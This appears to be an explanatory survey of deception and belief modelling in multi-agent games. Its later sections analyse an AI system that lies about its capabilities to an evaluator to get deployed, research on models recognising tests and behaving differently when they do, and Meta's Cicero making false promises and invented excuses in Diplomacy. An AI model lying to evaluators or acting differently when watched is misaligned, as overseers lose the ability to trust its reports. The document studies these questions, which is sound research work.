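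A buyer that values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5 gains 0.5 from the walk and 0.5 from the purchase if it chooses honestly. A DoM(1) buyer with the same tastes can simulate the seller, so it eats the apple at a loss of 0.5 and then buys the orange for 4.75. In the simplified game, every buyer does best by taking an apple this close, whatever its tastes. The simulated DoM(1) buyers do the same when the apple is up to about two steps away.

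A DoM(2) seller knows that all such buyers take the apple. It learns nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit.

| Buyer and seller | Orange-lover's first choice | Price of the orange | Orange-lover's total gain | Seller's average income from all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer, trusting seller | orange | 9 | 1 | 5.41 |
| Strategic buyer, trusting seller | apple | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.99 |
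| Strategic buyer, sceptical seller | apple | 5 | 4 | 5.00 |

Scepticism helps the seller very little here. It stops the seller from being misled, but the seller no longer gets the information that used to be worth 0.41. A seller who had never watched the buyer would also charge 5 for each fruit and earn 5. The buyer would gain more if the seller weren't watching, an average of 6.6 rather than 6.5, because it would no longer hide its preference by eating the fruit it likes less.

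A DoM(3) buyer understands the seller's scepticism but can do little about it. If the buyer went back to choosing honestly, the seller would take a long walk as proof of a very strong preference and overcharge it. Alon and colleagues find that this buyer mostly behaves like the DoM(1) buyer, with a few small ruses when the fruits are about equally far away. They conclude that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in settings like this one.

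Naive buyers, who choose honestly, can lose from the seller's scepticism. When the apple is seven steps away, a naive buyer will fetch it if it is worth at least 7, but a strategic one will do so only if it is worth at least about 7.5. A sceptical seller who sees someone fetch it should therefore charge about 7.5 rather than 7, and a naive buyer pays the difference. When a naive buyer takes a nearby fruit, the sceptical seller disregards the choice as evidence of the buyer's tastes. This does little harm in this game, where buyers never want the seller to know their tastes, but it would matter much more to someone who wanted to be understood.

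### Measuring what a choice gives away

Alon and colleagues measure concealment by the *mutual information* between the buyer's preferences r and its first choice a:

I(r; a) = H(a) − H(a | r).

H(a) is the entropy of the choice, −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about what the buyer will do. H(a | r) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the buyer's tastes. The difference measures how much knowing either the choice or the tastes reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if the buyer would act the same way whatever its tastes.

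In the simplified game, nine in ten naive buyers take the apple when it is one step away, so the entropy of the buyer's choice, H(a), is 0.47 bits. Knowing a buyer's tastes removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between tastes and choice is also 0.47 bits. A strategic buyer always takes the apple, so the choice reveals nothing about the buyer's tastes.

| Steps to the apple | Naive buyer | Strategic buyer |
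|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 0.75 bits |

When the fruits are equally far away, buyers who value the apple between 3.75 and 6.25 do equally well with either fruit, and the table is based on the assumption that they toss a coin. The full simulations show the same pattern. Naive choices reveal most when the fruits are about equally far away, and strategic buyers hide most when one of them is close. At some distances, the DoM(3) buyer reveals slightly less still. These buyers conceal their preferences because they want a low price and can predict the seller. Their reward doesn't include concealment itself, which some earlier researchers wrote into their agents' goals.

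Mutual information measures how well the buyer hides its preferences, not how much it misleads the seller. A buyer that always chose the fruit it liked less would reveal as much as an honest buyer to a seller who knew the trick, but would badly mislead a seller who didn't. So Alon and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how the buyer chooses with how the seller thinks it chooses. The divergence is large for the DoM(1) buyer and the DoM(0) seller, and much smaller after one round of escalation.

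The same divergence measures trust when applied to the seller's beliefs before and after the buyer's choice. In the simplified game, the trusting seller's belief changes by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, when the buyer walks nine steps for the orange, and by 0.15 bits when the buyer takes the apple. The sceptical seller's belief does not change when the buyer takes the apple.

### How far the escalation pays

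De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested deeper reasoning in four games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors, one with the usual three moves and two with five. In the fourth, each player had tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bid one in each of five rounds, and the higher token won.

Any player in these games can guarantee an average score of zero by playing at random, so an agent can profit from modelling its opponent only if the opponent has habits. Modelling is still worth trying, because a random program only comes out average in rock–paper–scissors programming competitions. The champion in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' play and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it.

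In all four games, agents that reasoned about their opponent's beliefs clearly beat agents that did not, and agents that reasoned one order deeper clearly beat those in turn. A third order added much less. This was true even in the games where three steps of reasoning do not lead back to the first move, as they do in rock–paper–scissors. The five-move version, in which each move is beaten by exactly one other, has a longer cycle, and the token game has no such cycle.

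These agents are also more flexible than the buyers and sellers. *How much does it help to know*, a short account of the study, explains that each extra order gives an agent one more hypothesis about its opponent, which it checks against what the opponent does. A DoM(2) seller instead assumes, without checking, that every buyer is at DoM(1), even one that has never tried to fool anybody.

Deeper reasoners can win more contests without becoming more common in a population. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) describes simulated societies in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception. Investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them, which led to a cycle of escalation.

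Berends (2024) found the opposite among traders in a master's thesis, *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*. In the simulation, agents of orders zero, one and two negotiated for the resources they needed to survive. An agent that fell short died, and a copy of a randomly chosen agent replaced it, occasionally with a different order. The deeper reasoners benefited in individual negotiations but took significantly longer to agree, so they ran short more often. They eventually died out, even in a second experiment in which agents remembered their partners and could refuse unsuitable ones.

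*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) reaches a similar result mathematically, with assumptions that favour the deceiver. A more sophisticated player can deceive a less sophisticated one and knows whether it has succeeded, while the victim cannot reason its way out. Even so, in every stable state of a typical game, everyone plays the same efficient action and has the lowest level of sophistication. If greater sophistication reduces a player's payoff, it is worth having in such a population only when a successful lie would gain more than that reduction.

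Deeper reasoning about others therefore seems to spread when agents depend on outguessing each other and thinking takes little time, and to disappear when they depend on making deals and thinking takes longer. The traders' situation is closer to that of most shops and offices than the investigators' is, though the thesis tests only one kind of negotiation. Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, also contrasts his results with the idea of an arms race, because the agents that reason most deeply end up harming themselves.

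Some mistakes about other agents may be useful. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) simulates the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot and end the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Perfectly rational players would end the game at once. In the simulation, natural selection favoured players with limited reasoning if they sometimes made mistakes and larger gains lay ahead, and an optimism bias evolved alongside the limited reasoning. The resulting behaviour was close to the average in experiments with people.

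### Seeing tricks that are not there

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) separates two easily confused steps: deciding how deeply to reason about another agent, and reasoning correctly at that depth. An agent can reason perfectly at the depth it chose and still have chosen the wrong depth. Alon et al. outlined this failure, and *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the full simulations.

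The setting is the ultimatum game of the previous section, with a DoM(2) receiver that knows a DoM(1) sender may pretend to be random. When it faces such a sender, the receiver recognises the pretence and rejects low offers to appear more demanding. This gets it better terms from the stingier kind of sender.

It needs five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, while a DoM(0) receiver needs two. This delay is ordinary caution and may be sensible where impostors are common.

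The larger loss comes from the simple threshold senders, which in these simulations almost always open with an offer of zero. A disguised sender would open with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, so the DoM(2) receiver rules out a disguise. Its hypotheses don't include a simple threshold sender, so it concludes that the sender is random. It therefore accepts most offers and never rejects often enough to discover its mistake. Because offers rise only after a rejection, they stay low. A DoM(0) receiver would have kept rejecting and, if it was patient, raised the offer to one half.

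Alon and colleagues present this as a model of paranoia, in which an agent takes simple behaviour for a plot. That description fits the slow recognition of random senders better than the more damaging error, in which the receiver ends up believing that the sender has no intentions at all. That belief looks more like helplessness than suspicion. Both errors occur because the receiver's list of possible partners leaves out the simple ones.

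The DoM(2) receiver suspected deception only when it expected others to act precisely, because it then read odd behaviour as deliberate. When all the simulated agents chose much more erratically, it mistook random offers for the mistakes of an ordinary DoM(1) sender.

The clinical evidence for a link with paranoia is thin so far. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* reports that most of 38 clinical studies found no association between theory of mind and delusions or paranoia. This counts against the older idea that paranoid patients are bad at reading minds. It leaves open whether they read too much into what others do, since an intact ability can still be misapplied. Alon and colleagues propose testing this by having people play against computer senders of different depths.

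Most people make the opposite mistake and trust too easily. Truth-Default Theory, reviewed in Sarkadi's *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), holds that people assume honesty until something in the situation makes them suspicious. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) cites work on agent societies in which agents had to lower this default trust in strangers to restore cooperation after deception. The simulations of over-deep reasoning suggest that agents can lower it too far. As one remedy, Alon and colleagues suggest that an agent give some probability to every depth of reasoning below its own, so that it never rules out a simple partner.

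### How a well-meaning agent can correct the mistake

In the cases so far, the informed agent has usually wanted the other agent to stay mistaken. A well-meaning agent that knows its partner takes it for an enemy wants to correct the mistake, but the partner expects an enemy to try to appear well-meaning too.

Suppose the guard now suspects the courier of smuggling. She is carrying only letters, and she knows what he suspects. Getting through the gate is worth 1 to an honest courier and 3 to a smuggler. She can respond in several ways.

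- She can say that she has only letters. A smuggler would say the same, so the guard learns nothing.
- She can offer to pay a fee of 2. An honest courier would be foolish to pay it and a smuggler would gain by it, so paying makes her look guilty.
- She can open her bag. This costs her a few minutes and would cost a smuggler everything.
- She can leave a deposit of 4, which she gets back once someone at the next town has checked her bag. A smuggler would lose more than the gate is worth to her.

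A signal of good intentions is convincing if a hostile agent would lose more by sending it than it could gain, while a friendly agent would lose less. A large sacrifice is not enough by itself, because an agent that plans to exploit trust often values it more than an honest agent does and will then give up more to get it. The best signals, like the open bag, remove the opportunity to do harm, which a friendly agent does not miss. Sarkadi reports that people who judge honesty from expressions and other behavioural cues do only slightly better than chance, so an earnest manner is not enough either.

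The sceptical seller reasons the same way. It disregards a buyer's choice of a fruit one step away, because a bluffer would choose it too, and trusts the choice more when bluffing would take more steps.

Good behaviour over time can also help, depending on how likely a hostile agent would be to behave the same way. If the guard thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the courier is a smuggler, and a smuggler would behave well on any given day with probability 0.9, then ten good days multiply the odds that she is honest by (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9. He still thinks she is more likely than not to be a smuggler. A single act that only one smuggler in twenty would risk multiplies those odds by 20 and leaves him about 83% sure that she is honest. She should look for a chance to let him see her refuse a betrayal that would have benefited a smuggler. The early honesty of the hostile senders in Ettinger and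 Jehiel's experiment deserved little weight because a hostile sender was likely to be honest at that stage.

None of this works on a guard who is already certain that she is a smuggler. It also fails if he acts on his suspicion in a way that keeps him from seeing any evidence, for example by never letting her near the gate. The receiver in the previous section does this when it rejects every offer once its tests fail. A well-meaning sender that triggers this rejection by accident cannot undo it, so it has to avoid looking strange in the first place.

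Sometimes the suspicious party can remove the reason for deception. Alon and colleagues stress that their buyers need a conflict of interest with the seller, as well as theory of mind, to become deceptive. In the simplified game with the apple one step away, a sceptical seller could promise in advance to charge 5 for either fruit. It would earn the same 5 as before, and the buyer could eat the fruit it liked. The promise must be binding, because a seller who saw a buyer walk nine steps for the orange would otherwise be tempted to charge 9.

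Costly signals and deposits work only if a hostile agent cares about its own losses. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* notes that deceivers who are willing to harm others even when they lose by it are probably impossible to deter. An agent suspected of this can't clear itself by showing that it has something to lose, so it would have to make the harm impossible, as the courier does when she opens her bag.

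## An AI system that misreads what its evaluator is testing

An informed agent may also lose because of the other agent's mistake. Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate this with a human who is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system mistakenly thinks she is testing it for dangerous capabilities, and she, the informed agent, knows this.

The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system observes its capability and reports "low" or "high". The human then decides whether to deploy the system.

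| | The real game | The game the system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | the capability and the report | only the report |
| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff from not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| System's payoff | 1 if she deploys it, −1 if not | the same |

The system is wrong about both what the human wants and what she can see, and it has a clear reason to lie only because it makes both errors. If it knew she could see its capability but still thought she feared high capability, it would expect her to refuse a highly capable system whatever it reported. If it knew she wanted honesty but thought she saw only the report, it could tell the truth and expect her to deploy it whether its capability was high or low.

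### Games that point to one another

A *multi-agent influence diagram* (MAID) represents a game as a graph. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. In the real game, dotted arrows run from the capability to both decisions and from the report to the human's decision. The system's version lacks the arrow from the capability to the human's decision.

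A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action, for each thing it might observe. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model that determines the expected payoffs. The diagram for this game has five nodes, while a game tree would need fifteen.

A single MAID assumes that everyone knows the game. In the incomplete-information version, there is a set of *subjective games*, one of which is the real one. Each subjective game consists of a diagram and each agent's beliefs about which game in the set is being played. The evaluation needs two, where Mᴴ is the diagram of the real game and Mᴬ the diagram the system has in mind:

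- Sᴴ = (Mᴴ; the human is certain of Sᴴ, the system is certain of Sᴬ)
- Sᴬ = (Mᴬ; the human is certain of Sᴬ, the system is certain of Sᴬ)

The real game is Sᴴ. The system's belief leads from Sᴴ to Sᴬ, and the human's belief in Sᴬ leads back to Sᴬ, so the system thinks the human also believes the game is Sᴬ. Every further step stays at Sᴬ. The system therefore correctly believes that the human knows what it thinks, but this doesn't help it, because it assumes that she agrees.

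No common prior fits these beliefs. If there were one, p, then averaging an agent's beliefs over p would have to give p back. But the system gives Sᴴ zero probability in both games, so

p(Sᴴ) = p(Sᴴ) × 0 + p(Sᴬ) × 0 = 0.

The prior would treat the real game as impossible, and the human could never have become certain of it by updating.

### What the mistake costs

The paper doesn't give the expected values below, but we can calculate them from its payoffs. A system that believes in Sᴬ always reports "low", because it expects that report to get it deployed. The human can either trust the report or check it and deploy the system only if it has told the truth.

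| | Human's expected payoff | System's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| System always reports "low", human trusts it | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 | 1.0 |
| System always reports "low", human checks | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| System is honest, human checks | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The human's knowledge of the capability raises her payoff from 0.4 to 0.9. Deploying only truthful systems is best for her whatever the system believes, so knowing about its mistake doesn't change her decision. Knowing about the mistake would matter if checking reduced her payoff, say by 0.2. An evaluator who assumed that the system was honest wouldn't check and would get 0.4, while one who knew about the mistake would check and get 0.7.

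This mistake hurts both sides, whereas the courier gained from the guard's mistake. Correcting it would raise the human's payoff from 0.9 to 1.0 and the system's from 0.8 to 1.0. Telling the system the purpose of the test may not be enough, because a human who was looking for dangerous capabilities would also want a truthful report and might say the same thing. Showing the system that the human already knows its capability would be more convincing, since the system would then have nothing to gain by hiding it.

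These payoffs assume that the human cares only about this one report. She may instead want to know whether the system would lie when it expected to gain by lying, in which case correcting its mistake would spoil the test. Suppose all the systems she tests are highly capable, 90% of them always tell the truth, and the rest lie whenever they expect to gain. Suppose also that deploying one of these opportunists is worth −5 to her, even if it told the truth in the test. If she explains the test convincingly, all the systems tell the truth, and deploying them all gives her an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per system tested. If she says nothing, the opportunists lie, she deploys only the honest systems, and her average is 0.9.

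### Why Nash equilibrium predicts too little

The evaluation has the same problem as the example in the first section, where an equilibrium could assign senseless behaviour to a southbound courier who existed only in the guard's mind. A full set of policies must include what the human would do in the game the system imagines, where she sees only the report. The real human gives that game zero probability, so any plan for it counts as a best response, even tossing a coin.

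The system responds to that plan because it thinks the imagined game is real. If it expects a coin toss, its report doesn't affect its expected payoff. Foxabbott and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which it always reports "low", but it could equally well always tell the truth or always lie. Since the real human deploys only truthful systems, her expected payoff could be anything from 0 to 1.

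They object that the system has no reason to expect a coin toss. It thinks the human is rational and sees the test the same way it does. A rational human who always heard "low" would deploy, because she would expect 0.4 from deploying and 0 from refusing.

A stricter concept, Bayesian equilibrium, requires best responses in every game in the set, which rules out this coin toss. Foxabbott and colleagues do not extend it to their diagrams, which describe the situation after the agents have formed their beliefs. Even if they did, more than one outcome would be possible. The system could always report "high", and the imagined human could plan to deploy only after "high". She would never hear "low", so planning to refuse after it would not lower her payoff. In the real game, the human would then refuse nine systems out of ten.

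### Working up from the innermost belief

Foxabbott and colleagues propose a *recursive best response* instead. It starts with the innermost belief and works outwards, so the number of layers must be finite. They use three for the evaluation, and assume that the system thinks the human expects it to tell the truth.

| Step | Agent | What the agent expects | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human as the system imagines her | honest reports | deploy after "low", refuse after "high" |
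| 2 | The system | deployment after "low" only | always report "low" |
| 3 | The real human | a report of "low" every time | deploy only if the report is true |

Each step removes one layer by replacing an agent's beliefs with the policy that follows from them. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* had already used the basic idea of solving another agent's influence diagram and replacing the decision with the resulting decision rule. If an agent has several decisions, the method works backwards from the last one. Here, it predicts that the human will get 0.9 and the system 0.8, although the system expects to get 1.

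The method is similar to the one used for interactive POMDPs, but here the agents can disagree about the structure of the game, such as who sees what. It also makes a more definite prediction than Nash equilibrium, but only because the modeller chooses the lowest layer, and other choices lead to different results.

| Reports that the imagined human expects | When she would deploy | What the system reports | Real human's payoff |
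|---|---|---|---|
| honest | after "low" | always "low" | 0.9 |
| random | after either report | anything, as every report does equally well | 0 to 1 |
| always false | after "high" | always "high" | 0.1 |

Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that honesty may be the default expectation. This is reasonable and matches level-k models of messages, in which the most naive sender tells the truth. But it is an assumption about what one agent thinks another expects, which would be hard to check.

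The number of layers can matter too. Suppose the probability of high capability were 0.3 instead of 0.1. With three layers, the system would still report "low" and expect the human to deploy it. With five, it would realise that she might foresee this report. Deploying a system that always reports "low" would be worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 to her, so it would expect her to refuse.

The modeller also has to know exactly what each agent believes. In the example, the system is certain that it is facing a capability test. Suppose instead that it assigns this a probability of q, and otherwise expects an honesty test in which the human checks the report. If its capability is high, the expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for lying and 1 − 2q for telling the truth, so it lies whenever q is above one half. As with the guard, a system that thinks the wrong belief is only more likely than not acts as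 though it were certain.

Finally, the method requires agents to be "open-minded": anything an agent might observe must be possible in some game to which the agent gives positive probability. This excludes complete surprises. If the human let slip before the report that she already knew the system's capability, the system would have observed something impossible in Mᴬ, and the method could not predict what the system would do.

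### An earlier network of diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014; first published in 2008) had already linked influence diagrams to represent conflicting beliefs. Each diagram, or *block*, represents one view of the game. Special nodes give the probability that an agent is using a particular block to make a decision.

In one example, Alice and Bob are baseball managers. Alice can tell a runner to try to steal a base, and Bob can call for a pitch that makes it easier to catch the runner. Both know that the runner is slow, but Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice believes he is fast. The network has one block in which the runner is slow and one in which he is fast. Bob assigns a probability of 0.2 to Alice deciding according to the first block and 0.8 to her deciding according to the second.

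Foxabbott and colleagues say that these networks assume a common prior. Gal and Pfeffer say that dropping this assumption is natural, and their examples support that view. In another version, Bob is certain that the runner is slow and that Alice is using a block in which the runner is certainly fast.

The two approaches differ more clearly in how they treat mistakes. Gal and Pfeffer separate an agent's best response from what it actually does. One block represents reality, and an agent that uses another block for its own decision departs from its best response. The AI system's false report would therefore count as a departure from rational play. Foxabbott and colleagues instead treat it as a rational response to a false belief, which is closer to how people usually talk about mistakes.

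The separation is still useful, because agents don't always choose the action they believe is best. Gal and Pfeffer describe a manager who expects to give in to social pressure with probability 0.3. Similarly, developers might have trained an AI system so thoroughly to be honest that it sometimes tells the truth even when it thinks lying would get it a better outcome. If a highly capable system does this with probability r, a human who checks gets 0.9 + 0.1r and one who trusts the report gets 0.4 + 0.6r. The recursive solution assumes that r is 0. If r is 0.5, the human gets 0.95 by checking and 0.7 by trusting.

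Gal and Pfeffer also show how an agent can estimate another's way of reasoning without knowing it in advance. Their rock–paper–scissors program assigned probabilities to whether its opponent was following a pattern, second-guessing the program or going a step further, and adjusted them as it played. It played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten leading programs from an earlier competition and beat them all. But the researchers had switched off the champion's habit of playing at random when it was losing, and had limited every opponent's memory to 100 rounds. An evaluator can collect similar evidence by running the same test on a system many times.

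### Does a silent evaluator deceive?

Suppose the human could choose whether to explain the test, which she never does in the example. The system believes that this is a capability test, by Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of belief. That belief is false and the human does not share it, so the question is whether she intends to influence the system's report.

An evaluator doesn't deceive the system if she never thinks of mentioning the test's purpose, if the system misreads clear instructions, or if she gives it a wrong description that she believes herself.

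The case is harder if the evaluator keeps quiet because she wants to see what the system does when it thinks its capabilities are at stake. She would have no reason to keep quiet if the system were certain to report the same way anyway, so by Ward and colleagues' test she intends to influence it. All three of their conditions for deception are met, but she has only let a false belief persist, like the courier who stayed off the north road until dark. By Sobel's standard, she deceives the system if it would have believed her had she explained what she was testing.

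If an evaluator tells the system that she is running a capability test when she is not, or designs the test to look like one, she causes the system's false belief about what she is testing and clearly deceives it. False descriptions also make later mistakes harder to correct, because a system that knows about them has less reason to believe a true description.

An evaluator's silence about the system's mistake seems more acceptable if the system knows that tests can have undisclosed purposes. A driving examiner doesn't announce which faults she is looking for, and nobody thinks she is deceiving the candidate. Developers could tell their systems in advance that tests work this way. A system would then be less likely to be certain of the wrong purpose, but it would also be less likely to reveal that it would lie if it were certain.

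### What language models recognise

The system in the example knows that it is being tested and is certain what the test is for. Researchers have mostly measured whether language models can recognise a test at all.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random example of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

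A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound, assuming the models answer honestly. The models may also rely partly on style, since all of them tended to judge records produced by Claude models as more like ordinary use.

How often models mention unprompted that they are being tested varies widely. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluation in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, and warned that they might notice without saying so.

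Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models for signs that they recognised tests without saying so. On prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. Yet at the best layer of each model, a simple measure of internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This measure barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. It may partly reflect differences in format, since maths questions and honesty tests don't look much like ordinary chat. Still, an evaluator who relies on what a system writes may not know what it has recognised, which the human in the example has to know.

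Recognising a test is also different from understanding its purpose. On records from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind the interaction, but usually did when they asked where the interaction came from. However, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood exactly what an alignment test was for.

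Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured something close to the mistake in the example. They collected 500 responses from the model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests from a safety test, which was meant to measure whether the model would refuse. They chose requests that were especially likely to make the model mention testing.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of responses | Refusals |
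|---|---|---|
| No test | 65% | 35% |
| A test of its capabilities only | 10% | 43% |
| A test of its safety only | 11% | 80% |
| Both | 7% | 54% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4% | 77% |

Responses too short to grade make up the rest. When Zhuang and Aranguri gave each request equal weight, the model refused 49% of the time when it mentioned only a capability test and 74% when it mentioned only a safety test.

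The requests themselves might explain some of this difference, so Zhuang and Aranguri also changed the model's reasoning directly. They took responses that had not mentioned testing, inserted a sentence about what the user was testing, and let the model continue. A sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse led to refusal rates 22 percentage points apart. (The results section describes the direction of these effects the wrong way round, but the discussion says that capability sentences led to fewer refusals.)

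Like the system in the example, Qwen often failed one test while reasoning about another, but it failed by showing its abilities rather than hiding them. The example assumes that a system wants to be deployed and expects high capability to prevent that. Qwen's responses look more like attempts to do well on whatever the test seemed to be. Li and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the ways a model might react to a test, so the example's motive is possible, but this experiment gives no evidence of it.

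It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had little or no effect on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore tests separately whether models detect an evaluation and whether detecting it changes how safely they behave.

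The example's least realistic assumption is probably that the system has one fixed belief about the test. For at least 44 of the 55 requests, Qwen mentioned only a capability test in some runs and only a safety test in others. An evaluator who faces such a mixture can still use the example's payoffs. If a system misreads the test in a share m of runs and is honest in the rest, trusting its reports gives the human 1 − 0.6m and checking them gives her 1 − 0.1m. Checking therefore adds 0.5m to her payoff, so if the system misreads the test in one run in ten, she should check whenever the effort of checking would subtract less than 0.05.

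## Diplomacy and hidden-role games: trained agents that talk about their plans

Players of the board game Diplomacy exchange hundreds of messages about what they plan to do, but the rules don't require them to follow through. Each of the seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. Every turn, they negotiate, mostly in private, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A player wins by capturing 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map. The players start out roughly equal, so each needs allies and will probably have to turn on them later. A player who wrongly takes a neighbour for an ally may leave a border undefended, and a neighbour who knows about the mistake can attack across it.

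### How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates in ordinary English. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Before writing to another player, Cicero chose moves for itself and for that player. A language model then wrote messages to fit those moves. If the plan was for Cicero to leave England alone and for England to attack Norway, the message to England would fit both moves.

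Cicero bases each message on its plan at the time of writing, but the plan can change before the orders are due. Suppose Cicero tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel, and Germany then makes a better offer that requires taking it. If Cicero accepts, its message to England was true when sent but is now false. England still believes the message, and Cicero has a record of the conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes the program as inferring players' beliefs and intentions from such conversations, so Cicero could know that England is mistaken about its plan.

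Cicero usually did not tell the other player about a hostile plan, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour. Cicero would generate candidate messages that were honest about its plan, but a filter for strategic usefulness would reject them all, so it sent nothing. In the next round of talks, it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human players, who often say so after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

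Cicero filters its messages for both honesty and advantage, so it goes silent when the truth would hurt it. A partner who understood this could treat silence as a warning. Suppose Cicero plans to attack a certain neighbour in one turn out of five, always goes silent when it does, and goes silent in a quarter of the other turns. After a silence, the probability of an attack is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%. A neighbour who thinks Cicero was just busy would still put the probability at 20%, and the apology afterwards makes that explanation more believable.

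### Did Cicero deceive?

Cicero's developers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them said it would never intentionally backstab. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game transcripts and concluded that these claims were false, giving several examples.

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
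- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, it said it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute breakdown, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The North Sea case is the most serious. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it reassured England. The promise concerned what France would do if someone else invaded, so matching messages to planned moves may have done little to prevent it. The attack on Russia is weaker evidence. Cicero may have meant to keep the agreement when it made it, and if so, it broke a promise but did not deceive anyone at the time. Cicero plainly invented the girlfriend, but that claim could not conflict with any planned move. Its honesty training covered its planned moves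 far better than its statements about itself, which also include the excuse about unseen messages.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals. They also think an honest commitment must be sincere when made and kept afterwards. A developer who says that Cicero never *intentionally* betrays an ally is making a narrower claim, but the North Sea case is evidence against that claim too.

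Selected transcripts can't show how often this happened. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games in which two to four people played alongside several copies of Cicero. The people knew that a program was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers used software to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the orders that followed.

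| Sender and recipient | Messages | Share flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than the people it played. But in a checked sample, only about half of the messages the software flagged were broken commitments, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The software looked only at specific moves, so it could not detect a false promise of alliance or anything a player left unsaid.

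The human players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of the messages from Cicero as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. They may have noticed attacks that followed a silence, or just distrusted a program. Their suspicions are poor evidence either way. They marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, but only five of these were among the 45 that the senders admitted were lies. Players also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of those to each other.

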